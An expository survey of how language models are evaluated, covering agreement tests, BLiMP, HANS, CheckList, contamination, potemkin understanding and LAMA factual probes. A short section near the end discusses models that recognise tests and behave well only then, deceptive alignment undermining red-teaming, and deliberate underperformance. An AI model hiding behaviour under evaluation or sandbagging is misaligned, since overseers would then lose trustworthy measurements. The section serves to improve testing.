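In "the keys to the cabinet", the word "cabinet" helps show whether a model just makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Linzen and colleagues call a noun an attractor if it comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. With "the keys to the cabinets", agreeing with the nearest noun would also produce "are", so the item couldn't show whether the model had used the subject. Most ordinary sentences have the same weakness. A network the researchers trained to predict the verb's number from only the nouns before it was still right about 95% of the time. A high average score on randomly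 chosen sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any grammar.

They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and tested LSTMs, the most successful recurrent networks of the time. One LSTM, trained directly to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, made errors on 0.83% of all sentences and 17.6% of those with four attractors, where the nearest-noun heuristic always fails. Relative clauses were harder. With a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a clause introduced by a word such as "that", and 25% when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

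Another LSTM, an ordinary language model, learned only by predicting the next word. It made errors on 6.78% of all sentences and did worse than random guessing on the hardest ones. Linzen and colleagues also tried a Google language model with 1.04 billion weights, almost 2,000 times as many as their own. On sentences with one attractor, it chose the wrong verb 28.5% of the time, and the small model did so 32.6% of the time. They concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that networks would need more direct training on grammar.

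### BERT takes the agreement test

Just over two years later, one of the three researchers, Goldberg (2019), reported much better results in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* from BERT, which had only learned to predict words. He had expected it to do worse than LSTMs, since a Transformer doesn't process words in sequence and gets their order only from the position vectors.

Because BERT uses context from both sides, Goldberg gave it the complete sentence with the verb masked and compared its scores for the two verb forms. Words after the verb can then reveal which form is correct. In "The keys to the cabinet [gap] antiques", for example, the plural "antiques" suggests "are", so he left out "is" and "are" when testing naturally occurring sentences. He also left out verbs that BERT's vocabulary doesn't contain as single tokens.

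On the Wikipedia sentences, both sizes of BERT chose the right verb 97% of the time with one attractor. With four attractors, the smaller model scored 97% and the larger one 96%. A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would have got all of these sentences wrong.

Goldberg also used nonsense sentences by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, who replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. The smaller BERT scored 83% on these and the larger one 80%, while the LSTM in the original study had scored 74%. The smaller BERT scored only 84% on nonsense sentences without attractors, so attractors don't explain the drop from 97%. The model probably gets some help from familiar combinations of words. The set is also small, with only nine pairs that had two attractors, so BERT's 89% on those means it got eight right.

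Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen built a third set of sentences from templates and also collected human judgments. The table gives percentages correct, with examples invented for illustration.

| Position of the verb | Example | BERT base | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The boy laughs | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The boy near the girls laughs | 85 | 57 | 85 |
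| After a relative clause | The boy that the girls like laughs | 89 | 50 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | The boy the girls like laughs | 86 | 52 | 82 |
| Inside a reported statement | The girls said the boy laughs | 83 | 99 | 93 |

Goldberg suggested that the LSTM's 99% in the last row reflects overfitting to one construction, given how badly it did elsewhere. He took BERT's results as a sign of real syntactic generalisation, but warned against comparing the columns directly. BERT could see the words after the verb, had been trained on different text and more of it, and was tested on a slightly different set of items. The experiment can't show which of these differences, if any, made BERT better than the LSTM. Size alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since the smaller BERT beat the larger one on many of the constructions.

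### Sixty-seven kinds of minimal pair

Agreement is only one part of grammar. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), covers 12 areas of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and phrases labelled with their grammatical properties.

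The standard test compares the probabilities of two whole sentences. A left-to-right model gives a sentence of *n* words the log probability

log P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = Σᵢ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Longer sentences and rarer words lower the probability a model gives a sentence, whether or not the grammar is right, so the two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Even so, words after the critical one can affect the result. A model might give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" rarely follows "is", and not because it predicted "are" after "the cats". When Warstadt and colleagues compared the whole-sentence method with methods that score only the critical word, the results differed for some sets of pairs but were broadly similar overall.

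For the human baseline, people recruited online chose the better sentence in five pairs from each set, with 20 people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6%. The individual figure is the fairer comparison for a single model, because a majority vote cancels out one person's lapses. The table shows some of the results as percentages correct, where guessing would give 50.

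| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
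| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
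| All 12 areas | | | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which normally need a negative or similar context. Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word can't be moved to the front. The models did best on agreement and worst on islands and on rules that depend partly on meaning. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2% overall, so counting such sequences isn't enough to pass the test.

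GPT-2 scored well on agreement, but an attractor between subject and verb lowered its accuracy by 22 points, although it stayed above chance. Models also made errors on questions and relative clauses. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", there is a gap after "find" where its object would normally go, because "what" fills that role. Models could usually reject a sentence in which "what" had no gap to fill, but they failed to reject "Brett knew that many waiters find", which has a gap and nothing to fill it. A model that had learned the connection between "what" and the gap should get both right. Warstadt and colleagues therefore warn against inferring human-like knowledge from a good score on one kind of pair.

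*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition (2023)* criticises the test sentences because the templates often produce implausible meanings and little variety in structure. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because 1,000 pairs with nearly the same structure provide little evidence of how a model handles the rule in other sentences. As for implausibility, "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so the difference in probability should still come from the grammar.

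The areas that were hard for models in 2019 may not be hard for current ones. Warstadt and colleagues retrained an LSTM and Transformer-XL, an early Transformer language model, on different amounts of text. They estimated that, at the observed rate of improvement, these models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest areas. But their results for GPT-2 suggest that such estimates are unreliable. Transformer-XL scored 48.4% on islands after training on 103 million tokens and gained about 0.4 points each time its training text doubled. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, about six doublings more, which should have added only 2 or 3 points, but it scored 70.6%. The models also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference in scores.

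### Three tests from psycholinguistics

Most of these tests concern grammatical form. In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) tested whether BERT also uses the meaning of a sentence, with items taken from experiments on people. Those experiments measured each word's cloze probability, which is the share of people who choose it to fill a blank when they have plenty of time. They also measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which is generally stronger for words that don't fit the context. Ettinger chose experiments in which the two measures disagreed because the N400 didn't reflect something that people took into account when they had time.

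The first test requires inference from everyday knowledge. In one item, a man can't get the red mark of a woman's kiss off his face, and the next sentence ends with him asking her "to stop wearing that ____". People answer "lipstick". The test compares this with "mascara", which belongs to the same category but doesn't fit, and "bracelet". Across 34 such contexts, the larger BERT gave the expected word the highest probability of the three 79.4% of the time. When Ettinger required a lead of more than 0.01 in probability, this fell to 58.8%. The expected word was among BERT's five most likely words in 52.9% of contexts. Shuffling the words of the first sentence reduced this to 39.2%, so BERT used their order, but single words such as "touchdown" were sometimes enough to suggest the answer ("football"). In one failure, a father hands his son something after heavy snow has blocked the drive.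 BERT's top five were "note", "letter", "gun", "blanket" and "newspaper", which can all be handed to somebody but wouldn't clear the snow.

The second test reverses who does what to whom. The expected ending of "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ____" is "served". Swapping "customer" and "waitress" makes "served" unlikely, although the words in the sentence are the same. The larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the original context than in the reversed one in 86.4% of cases, and the smaller BERT in 75.0%. With the 0.01 threshold, these figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. For people, the average difference in cloze probability was 0.233.

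So BERT's predictions do depend on the roles, but often only slightly. In the restaurant example, reversing the roles lowered the larger model's probability for "served" by 0.6, a large change, yet "served" was still its first choice. Across all the role items, people's preferred verb was among the larger model's top five only 37.5% of the time. Ettinger attributes this to weak knowledge of events or of what the roles imply, since the model evidently distinguished the two word orders.

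The third test, on negation, has attracted the most attention. It uses simple sentences such as "A robin is a ____" and "A robin is not a ____", with "bird" and "tree" as the possible answers. Both sizes of BERT always gave the true answer the higher probability in the affirmative sentences and never did in the negative ones. After "A robin is not a", the larger BERT's two most likely words were "robin" and "bird".

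Results were less uniform on sixteen further contexts. Some were sentences a person might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ____", where the choice is between "difficult" and "easy". The larger BERT preferred the true answer for all of the natural negative sentences but none of the unnatural ones, such as a sentence denying that vitamins are very good. Ettinger suspects that BERT had seen more statements like the natural ones in training.

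Her explanation for the failures is that language models learn to predict words, not to judge whether statements are true, and "not" often does little to narrow down the next word. People seldom write that a robin is not a tree, so "bird" could be the better prediction even for a model that represented negation correctly. The N400 indicates that people also expect "bird" more than "tree" after "A robin is not a", even though they understand the sentence. The test shows that BERT's probabilities don't track truth in these sentences, but researchers would need other tests to find out whether it represents negation at all.

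### Larger tests and later models

Ettinger acknowledged that her test sets were small. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) enlarged two of them to about 1,500 sentences each and tested 22 models. They generated most of the new sentences with GPT-3 and filtered them by hand. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which the intended word was among a model's top five predictions. "Category" refers to affirmative sentences such as "A robin is a ____".

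| Model | Roles, original | Roles, enlarged | Category, original | Category, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 37.5 | 21.5 | 100.0 | 53.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 55.7 | 26.1 | 94.4 | 53.7 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 50.0 | 29.0 | 100.0 | 45.3 |
| GPT-3 | 44.4 | 24.6 | 94.4 | 63.3 |

On the new items, BERT no longer scored perfectly on categories, and GPT-3 was not even the best model on the role items it had generated. But these items are also hard for people. When two people filled the blanks in 100 of the new role sentences, only 10% of their answers matched the intended verb, and they agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance. Many of the sentences must have several good endings, so a low score on them is poor evidence that a model has misunderstood who did what to whom.

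Most models did better on negation with new test items than with the original ones. Shivagunde and colleagues measured how often a model's most likely word changed when they added "not". For the larger BERT, the figure rose from 33.3% on the original items to 40.3% on items written by GPT-3 and 53.5% on a set made from templates. GPT-3 scored 100% on all three. The researchers suggest that the original test, which was small, may have been misleading about BERT.

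However, Shivagunde and colleagues' measure differs from Ettinger's because it counts any change in a model's answer as sensitivity to negation, even if the new sentence is false. In Ettinger's results, the larger BERT's top word changed from "bird" after "A robin is a" to "robin" after "A robin is not a", which their measure would count as a success. GPT-3's 100% shows that "not" always changed its answer, but not that the new answers were true. The higher scores therefore don't contradict Ettinger's finding or show that GPT-3 had overcome the problem.

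### Probabilities or questions?

If a model can follow instructions, asking it whether a sentence is grammatical seems easier than comparing sentence probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches on the same items. For "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the direct method checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability. One kind of prompt asks whether each sentence is "a good sentence of English" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Another shows both sentences and asks which is better.

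Hu and Levy tested three GPT-3 models and three versions of Flan-T5, a Google model fine-tuned on instructions. Flan-T5 learned by filling gaps, as BERT did, so it doesn't directly provide the probability of a whole sentence. They therefore masked each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the correct words. The grammar items came from BLiMP and a similar collection, and other items tested word prediction and plausibility.

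The direct method nearly always gave the best scores. When models were asked questions instead, showing both sentences together worked better than asking about each one alone, at least for models that scored above chance. This makes sense because a model that tends to answer "Yes" to everything can still pick the better of two sentences. The answers to questions correlated more weakly with the direct probabilities as the task became less like predicting the next word.

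To answer a question about grammar, a model has to apply what it learned to the quoted sentence and then report the result. It can fail at the second step even if its probabilities follow the rule, so wrong answers don't prove that it hasn't learned the grammar. Hu and Levy tried only three wordings and gave the models no worked examples, either of which may have widened the gap between the models' answers and their probabilities. They also left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. We therefore can't tell from their results how large the gap is in current chatbots, which have had much more training in answering questions.

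Restricted access to models makes their knowledge of grammar harder to test. OpenAI, for example, removed the option of obtaining probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. Without those probabilities, outside researchers can't run BLiMP's standard comparison on a model and have to rely on its answers.

### The dispute over grammatical knowledge

In 2023, the linguist Roni Katzir used ChatGPT's answers about two English sentences to argue that large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. He was replying to Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that the models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. People make agreement errors when they are distracted and correct them when they have time. Katzir sees no such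 distinction in language models. He writes that when they fail "it is their competence that is at fault", and that more time would not help them.

Hu and Levy take no side in the wider dispute, but they suggest that the distinction between competence and performance could apply to models after all. A model's competence would be the information in its sentence probabilities, and its performance would be how it answers questions. They also point out that giving a model worked examples, or letting it write out some reasoning first, can correct its errors. This is a good reply to Katzir's claim about time, but it doesn't answer the objection that even the probabilities are wrong for some constructions, as BLiMP showed for the models of 2019.

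This reflects a disagreement about what counts as knowing grammar. On a demanding view, a model must be able to apply a rule to any words, as speakers can with words they have never heard. By this standard, BERT's drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences counts against it, though 80 to 83% is still well above chance. Warstadt and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2 could match people on agreement without some general notion of singular and plural, but they say this is hard to rule out without further evidence, such as tests with invented words. Rogers and colleagues argue that BERT's insensitivity to negation and malformed input undermines the claims about its syntax. Their point about malformed input is fair, but the one about negation is weaker, because a model could get every verb ending right without knowing which statements are true.

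In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reject both the claim that language models have made linguistic theory unnecessary and the claim that the models' success is irrelevant to the study of human language. They treat the models as working examples of a system that learns much of grammar from use, with graded preferences instead of strict rules. The results above fit this description fairly well. BERT's accuracy on agreement varies with the construction and the familiarity of the words, which would be surprising if it applied one exact rule. But it also handles four attractors in a row, which a nearest-noun heuristic could not, and the experiments that erased grammatical number from its vectors showed that it uses the noun's number to choose the verb.

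These tests don't settle whether people learn grammar in the same way. Agreement across attractors was long a standard argument that human speakers must represent the structure of sentences. A network without built-in grammatical rules can now do the task, so success at it can't by itself show that such rules are innate. But BERT learned from far more language than a child hears, so its success doesn't show that children learn without innate rules either.

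## Does a model that passes a test pass it for the right reason?

A model can pass a behavioural test without having the ability the test is meant to measure if there is another way to do the task. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter post, describes a system that successfully picked out malignant skin cancers in photographs, partly by checking for a ruler. The ruler was a useful clue in those photographs, but it has nothing to do with cancer.

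How much a correct answer tells us depends on what a heuristic would have answered. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model matches verbs to their subjects or to the nearest noun. On "The boy laughs" both procedures succeed equally often, so a correct answer leaves the odds at 50:50, and so would a million more items like it. On "The boy near the girls laughs", suppose that the subject rule succeeds 95% of the time and the nearest-noun heuristic 5%. By Bayes' rule, one correct answer raises the probability that the model uses the subject to

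(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

This calculation covers only the two procedures we thought of. The model may be using a third that also gets the second sentence right.

### Three shortcuts in an inference task

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses test items to distinguish models that can do natural language inference from models that rely on heuristics. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", meaning that the second sentence must be true if the first is. A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains all those words but does not entail that the actor paid the judge, so a model that only checks for shared words would get it wrong.

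Their test set, HANS, targets three heuristics. Each one in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a sentence entails | A wrong inference that results |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | anything made up only of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
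| Constituent | any complete unit of its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics because the heuristics work well on MultiNLI, the standard training collection. Among its training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 are counterexamples, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the counterexamples, only the first sentence contains a negation. A model can learn to treat such a negation as a sign of contradiction and keep using the overlap heuristic for everything else.

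HANS has 30,000 pairs, which a program generated from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of them and the wrong one for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't find the answer by judging which event is more likely. They fine-tuned the base version of BERT on MultiNLI, and it got 84% of the ordinary test items right. The table shows its scores on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

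| Heuristic | Correct where the heuristic is right (%) | Correct where the heuristic is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

These six figures show that BERT answered "entails" almost every time, although their average, 55%, would look like guessing on its own. BERT got none right when the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". However, HANS scores vary between training runs of the same model.

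People can answer most of the items correctly. Three linguists scored 97% on a sample and people recruited online scored 76%. The online participants did about equally well whether the right answer was "entails" (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics don't seem to have caused their mistakes.

But the three heuristics can't explain BERT's 84% accuracy on ordinary items. They apply only when every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, and such pairs make up about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training data. BERT must have used something else on nearly all ordinary items, but HANS doesn't show whether that was a looser version of the overlap heuristic, other cues or some real grasp of the sentences.

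### An argument test without the argument

People who write test items can also leave cues in them by accident. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines how BERT does on a test of reasoning. One item gives the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google", and the model has to choose the assumption that connects them, either "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" or "All other search engines redirect to Google". The best of 20 runs of the larger BERT scored 77%, and people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were suspicious of a score so close to people's because there were only 1,210 training items, and they don't explain what a monopoly or a search engine is.

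Niven and Kao looked for words that give the answer away, and measured two things for each. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two options. Productivity is the share of those items in which that option is correct. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Always choosing the option with "not", and guessing when that is impossible, would therefore score

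0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%

In the test portion alone, "not" was even less useful. So this one word can't account for BERT's score of 77%, and BERT must have used other information.

To find out whether that information came from the argument, Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason and gave BERT only the two options. BERT still reached 71% in its best run, even though it had no argument to complete. They attribute the remaining six points to the reason and the claim, because restoring only the reason added four points and restoring only the claim added two. This isn't very convincing, because the figures come from the best runs of separately trained models. In the median run, restoring the reason lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.4%.

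A balanced version of the test gives much better evidence of whether a model passes for the right reason. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, the other option becomes correct. Each option is right once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the options scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53% in its best run and 50.5% in its median run.

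Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what BERT learned from this dataset, but it doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn to follow arguments from better data, since the original items rewarded it for using the cues.

### CheckList

HANS and the balanced arguments each test for a shortcut that someone already suspected. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, wanted a more systematic search and borrowed the idea from software testing. Their method, CheckList, has testers draw up a table. The rows are capabilities a task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test:

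- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers. For example, a model that classifies opinions should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. If a tweet asks an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should leave the predicted opinion the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the predicted opinion more positive.

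The last two types compare a model's predictions before and after the change, so nobody has to label the original texts. Templates and suggestions from a masked language model help testers produce many items quickly.

Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and tested how it handled negation. It was 91.5% accurate on ordinary test reviews containing a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of sentences in which a negation at the end reverses a bad impression, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa failed on only 7.2% of these sentences, while three commercial systems failed on 90 to 100%. Evidently most negations in the reviews were easier, so BERT's average accuracy on them did not reveal this failure.

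CheckList also showed that a fine-tuned model can fail to use information that BERT's vectors contain. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a probe on BERT can identify types of names very accurately. Yet when they changed the name in one of two matching questions, a BERT fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions still labelled the pair as duplicates 35.1% of the time.

In a small experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing this duplicate-question model. People working without help found 2.2 serious faults on average, those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. The method is good at finding faults, but passing shows only that a model avoided the faults someone thought to test for. Ribeiro and colleagues note that passing their simple fairness checks doesn't show that a model is fair.

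Some of the failures they report also reveal little about the model. The film-review BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds, but the model's training data had only positive and negative labels, so it had not been trained to give neutral sentences a probability in that range.

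### When failure isn't inability

Concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test is the reverse of the mistake that HANS exposed. Linguists guard against this by distinguishing competence from performance. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare people with machines.

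He gives an example from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them objects that rest on a surface or float in the air, babies look longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised. In other cases, the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

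Firestone's three guidelines for a fair comparison come mainly from research on image recognition, but they also apply to language models:

1. Give the machine human limits. For instance, researchers could hide the words after a missing verb from BERT, because a person reading from left to right has not seen them yet.
2. Give people the machine's limits. If a model has to choose between two verbs, people should choose between the same two.
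3. Fit the task to each of them. Asking questions is the natural way to test a person's grammar, but Hu and Levy's results favour comparing sentence probabilities for a model.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports a related finding by Hu and Frank that extra demands in a task can hide what a model can do.

Comparisons between models and people can also mislead by judging the models against an inflated idea of what people can do, an error that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Online participants scored only 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 of the 200 people for getting very simple control items wrong.

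BERT may have failed HANS because of its training data. It is very good at making verbs agree with distant subjects, so McCoy and colleagues think it probably had the necessary information about subjects and objects, but that MultiNLI didn't show it how to use this information for inference. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, and its accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%).

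This could still mean that BERT had memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, each time leaving some templates out of training. BERT got 84% right on sentences beginning with words such as "probably", though it had not trained on that template, so it had learned something more general. But it had apparently learned to give every passive sentence the same answer. When training included only passives that entailed the second sentence, BERT got 0% of the non-entailing passives right, and when it included only non-entailing passives, BERT got 0% of the entailing ones right.

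The added training made the old heuristics less useful, which may have let BERT use knowledge it already had, but it also taught BERT new material, including a new heuristic. We can't tell from the experiment how much each effect contributed. This is a general difficulty with the competence-performance distinction, because researchers can use it to excuse any failure if they don't have to say what the obstacle was. The distinction becomes testable when researchers name the obstacle and remove it without also teaching the ability, as they did in the experiments with babies.

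HANS, the argument test and CheckList all examined models fine-tuned for particular tasks. Chang and Bergen (2024), in *Language Model Behavior*, left such models out of their survey of more than 250 studies. They argue that fine-tuning can make a model pick up accidental patterns in a small dataset and forget some of the grammar it had learned. The results of the three tests therefore don't overturn the evidence that pretrained BERT handles agreement, but they do show that whatever BERT learned in pretraining didn't stop it from adopting shortcuts afterwards.

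### Test items in the training data

A pretrained model may also have seen the test sentences during training. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, the source of Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences, and may have already predicted some of the same missing words there. Memorization could therefore explain part of its 97% on sentences with four attractors, but memorizing whole sentences can't explain its 83% on nonsense sentences.

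The problem is worse for recent chatbots, because they learn from much larger collections of web text, and many tests are on the web with their answers. A model doesn't need to have seen the exact item. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions studies suggesting that language models may solve problems by "approximate retrieval", that is, by recalling something similar.

Suppose a model has seen 40 of the 100 questions on a test and remembers all 40 answers. If it gets half of the other 60 right, it scores 70%, although we should expect only 50% on new questions. We can then learn little about the ability from the old score, but the test format may still be fine. Testers can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and a clear drop in the score would suggest that memory had helped. They can also change a question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as Niven and Kao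 did by negating claims.

Using test material newer than a model's training data also helps rule out memorisation. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise literary techniques, using poems they wrote themselves and others from competitions held after the models' training data ended.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

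Mancoridis and colleagues raise a problem that new test items alone don't solve. An exam contains only a tiny share of the questions one could ask about a concept. It works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few good questions will reveal it.

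They express this formally. Let *f* be a person's interpretation of a concept, a function that labels every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f*\* be the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A small set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if

*f* in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. But a language model could answer them correctly without understanding it, if the model misunderstands the concept in ways that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story.

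"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The paper then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. Models got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, where guessing would give 50%. They also failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

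Definitions may be easier partly because textbooks and websites repeat them often, whereas a new example requires the model to apply the rule. The gap would then be another effect of training data.

The claim that people wouldn't show this gap has weaker support. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Someone who knows how many syllables a haiku needs may still miscount them. Without human results, the comparison doesn't meet Firestone's standard. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may have different error rates.

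A high score on a random sample of exam questions predicts a high score on other questions of the same kind, as Mancoridis and colleagues accept. Whatever the rates are, it doesn't by itself predict success at a different task, so testers who want to know whether a model can apply a concept have to test that directly. Even a few correct applications may not be enough. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct answers about examples as well as a correct definition, they were only modestly better at predicting which models would get ten further questions right.

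### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The retrained BERT gives some reason to doubt this. On a separate set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the HANS-like training raised its accuracy on non-entailing pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because most HANS sentences are short.

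A chatbot that can recognise a test might change its behaviour much more systematically. This is most serious for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it gives harmful advice. Barez and colleagues list red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, among the safety measures that deceptive alignment could undermine.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of certain requests, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test items, it will give harmful answers to only 2% of them. Adding more items of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate.

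Such a test can still show some of what a model can do. A harmful answer shows that the model can give one, and a solved problem shows that it can solve that problem, provided it hasn't memorised the answer. Failing to solve a problem is weaker evidence that the model can't, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform. If the model gives no harmful answers, that supports predictions only about situations it treats the same way as the test.

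Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using requests from real users. They can also train a separate classifier to tell the test items from real requests. If even a strong classifier fails, the model probably can't tell them apart either. If the classifier succeeds, testers still need to find out whether the model uses the difference. They could try an erasure experiment, but it would have the same weaknesses here as in the studies of grammar.

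## How much factual knowledge does a pretrained model hold?

A test of factual knowledge should detect what a model remembers from its training text, even though such memory can spoil a test of grammar or reasoning. BERT was trained to fill gaps in text, so its factual knowledge can conveniently be tested in the same way. If it fills the gap in "Dante was born in ____" with "Florence", it has apparently learned where Dante was born. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a large test from such gaps, called LAMA (Language Model Analysis), to find out whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence).

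### Facts as cloze tests

By Petroni and colleagues' definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They took facts from four sources:

- Google-RE has 5,527 facts from Wikipedia about where and when people were born and where they died.
- T-REx has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as native language and manufacturer.
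- ConceptNet has 11,458 pieces of common sense, such as what ravens can do.
- SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, from which they rewrote 305 as statements with a gap.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses one handwritten template per relation for Google-RE and T-REx, such as "[S] was born in [O]". For ConceptNet, it takes an existing sentence containing both the subject and the object and masks the object.

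Every answer in LAMA has to be a single token from a list of about 21,000 that all the tested models share. LAMA leaves out facts with longer answers because they would require several predictions in a row, and the score would then depend on how the researchers combined them. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", the larger BERT's first choice was "dogs", which counts as wrong because the expected answer is "dog".

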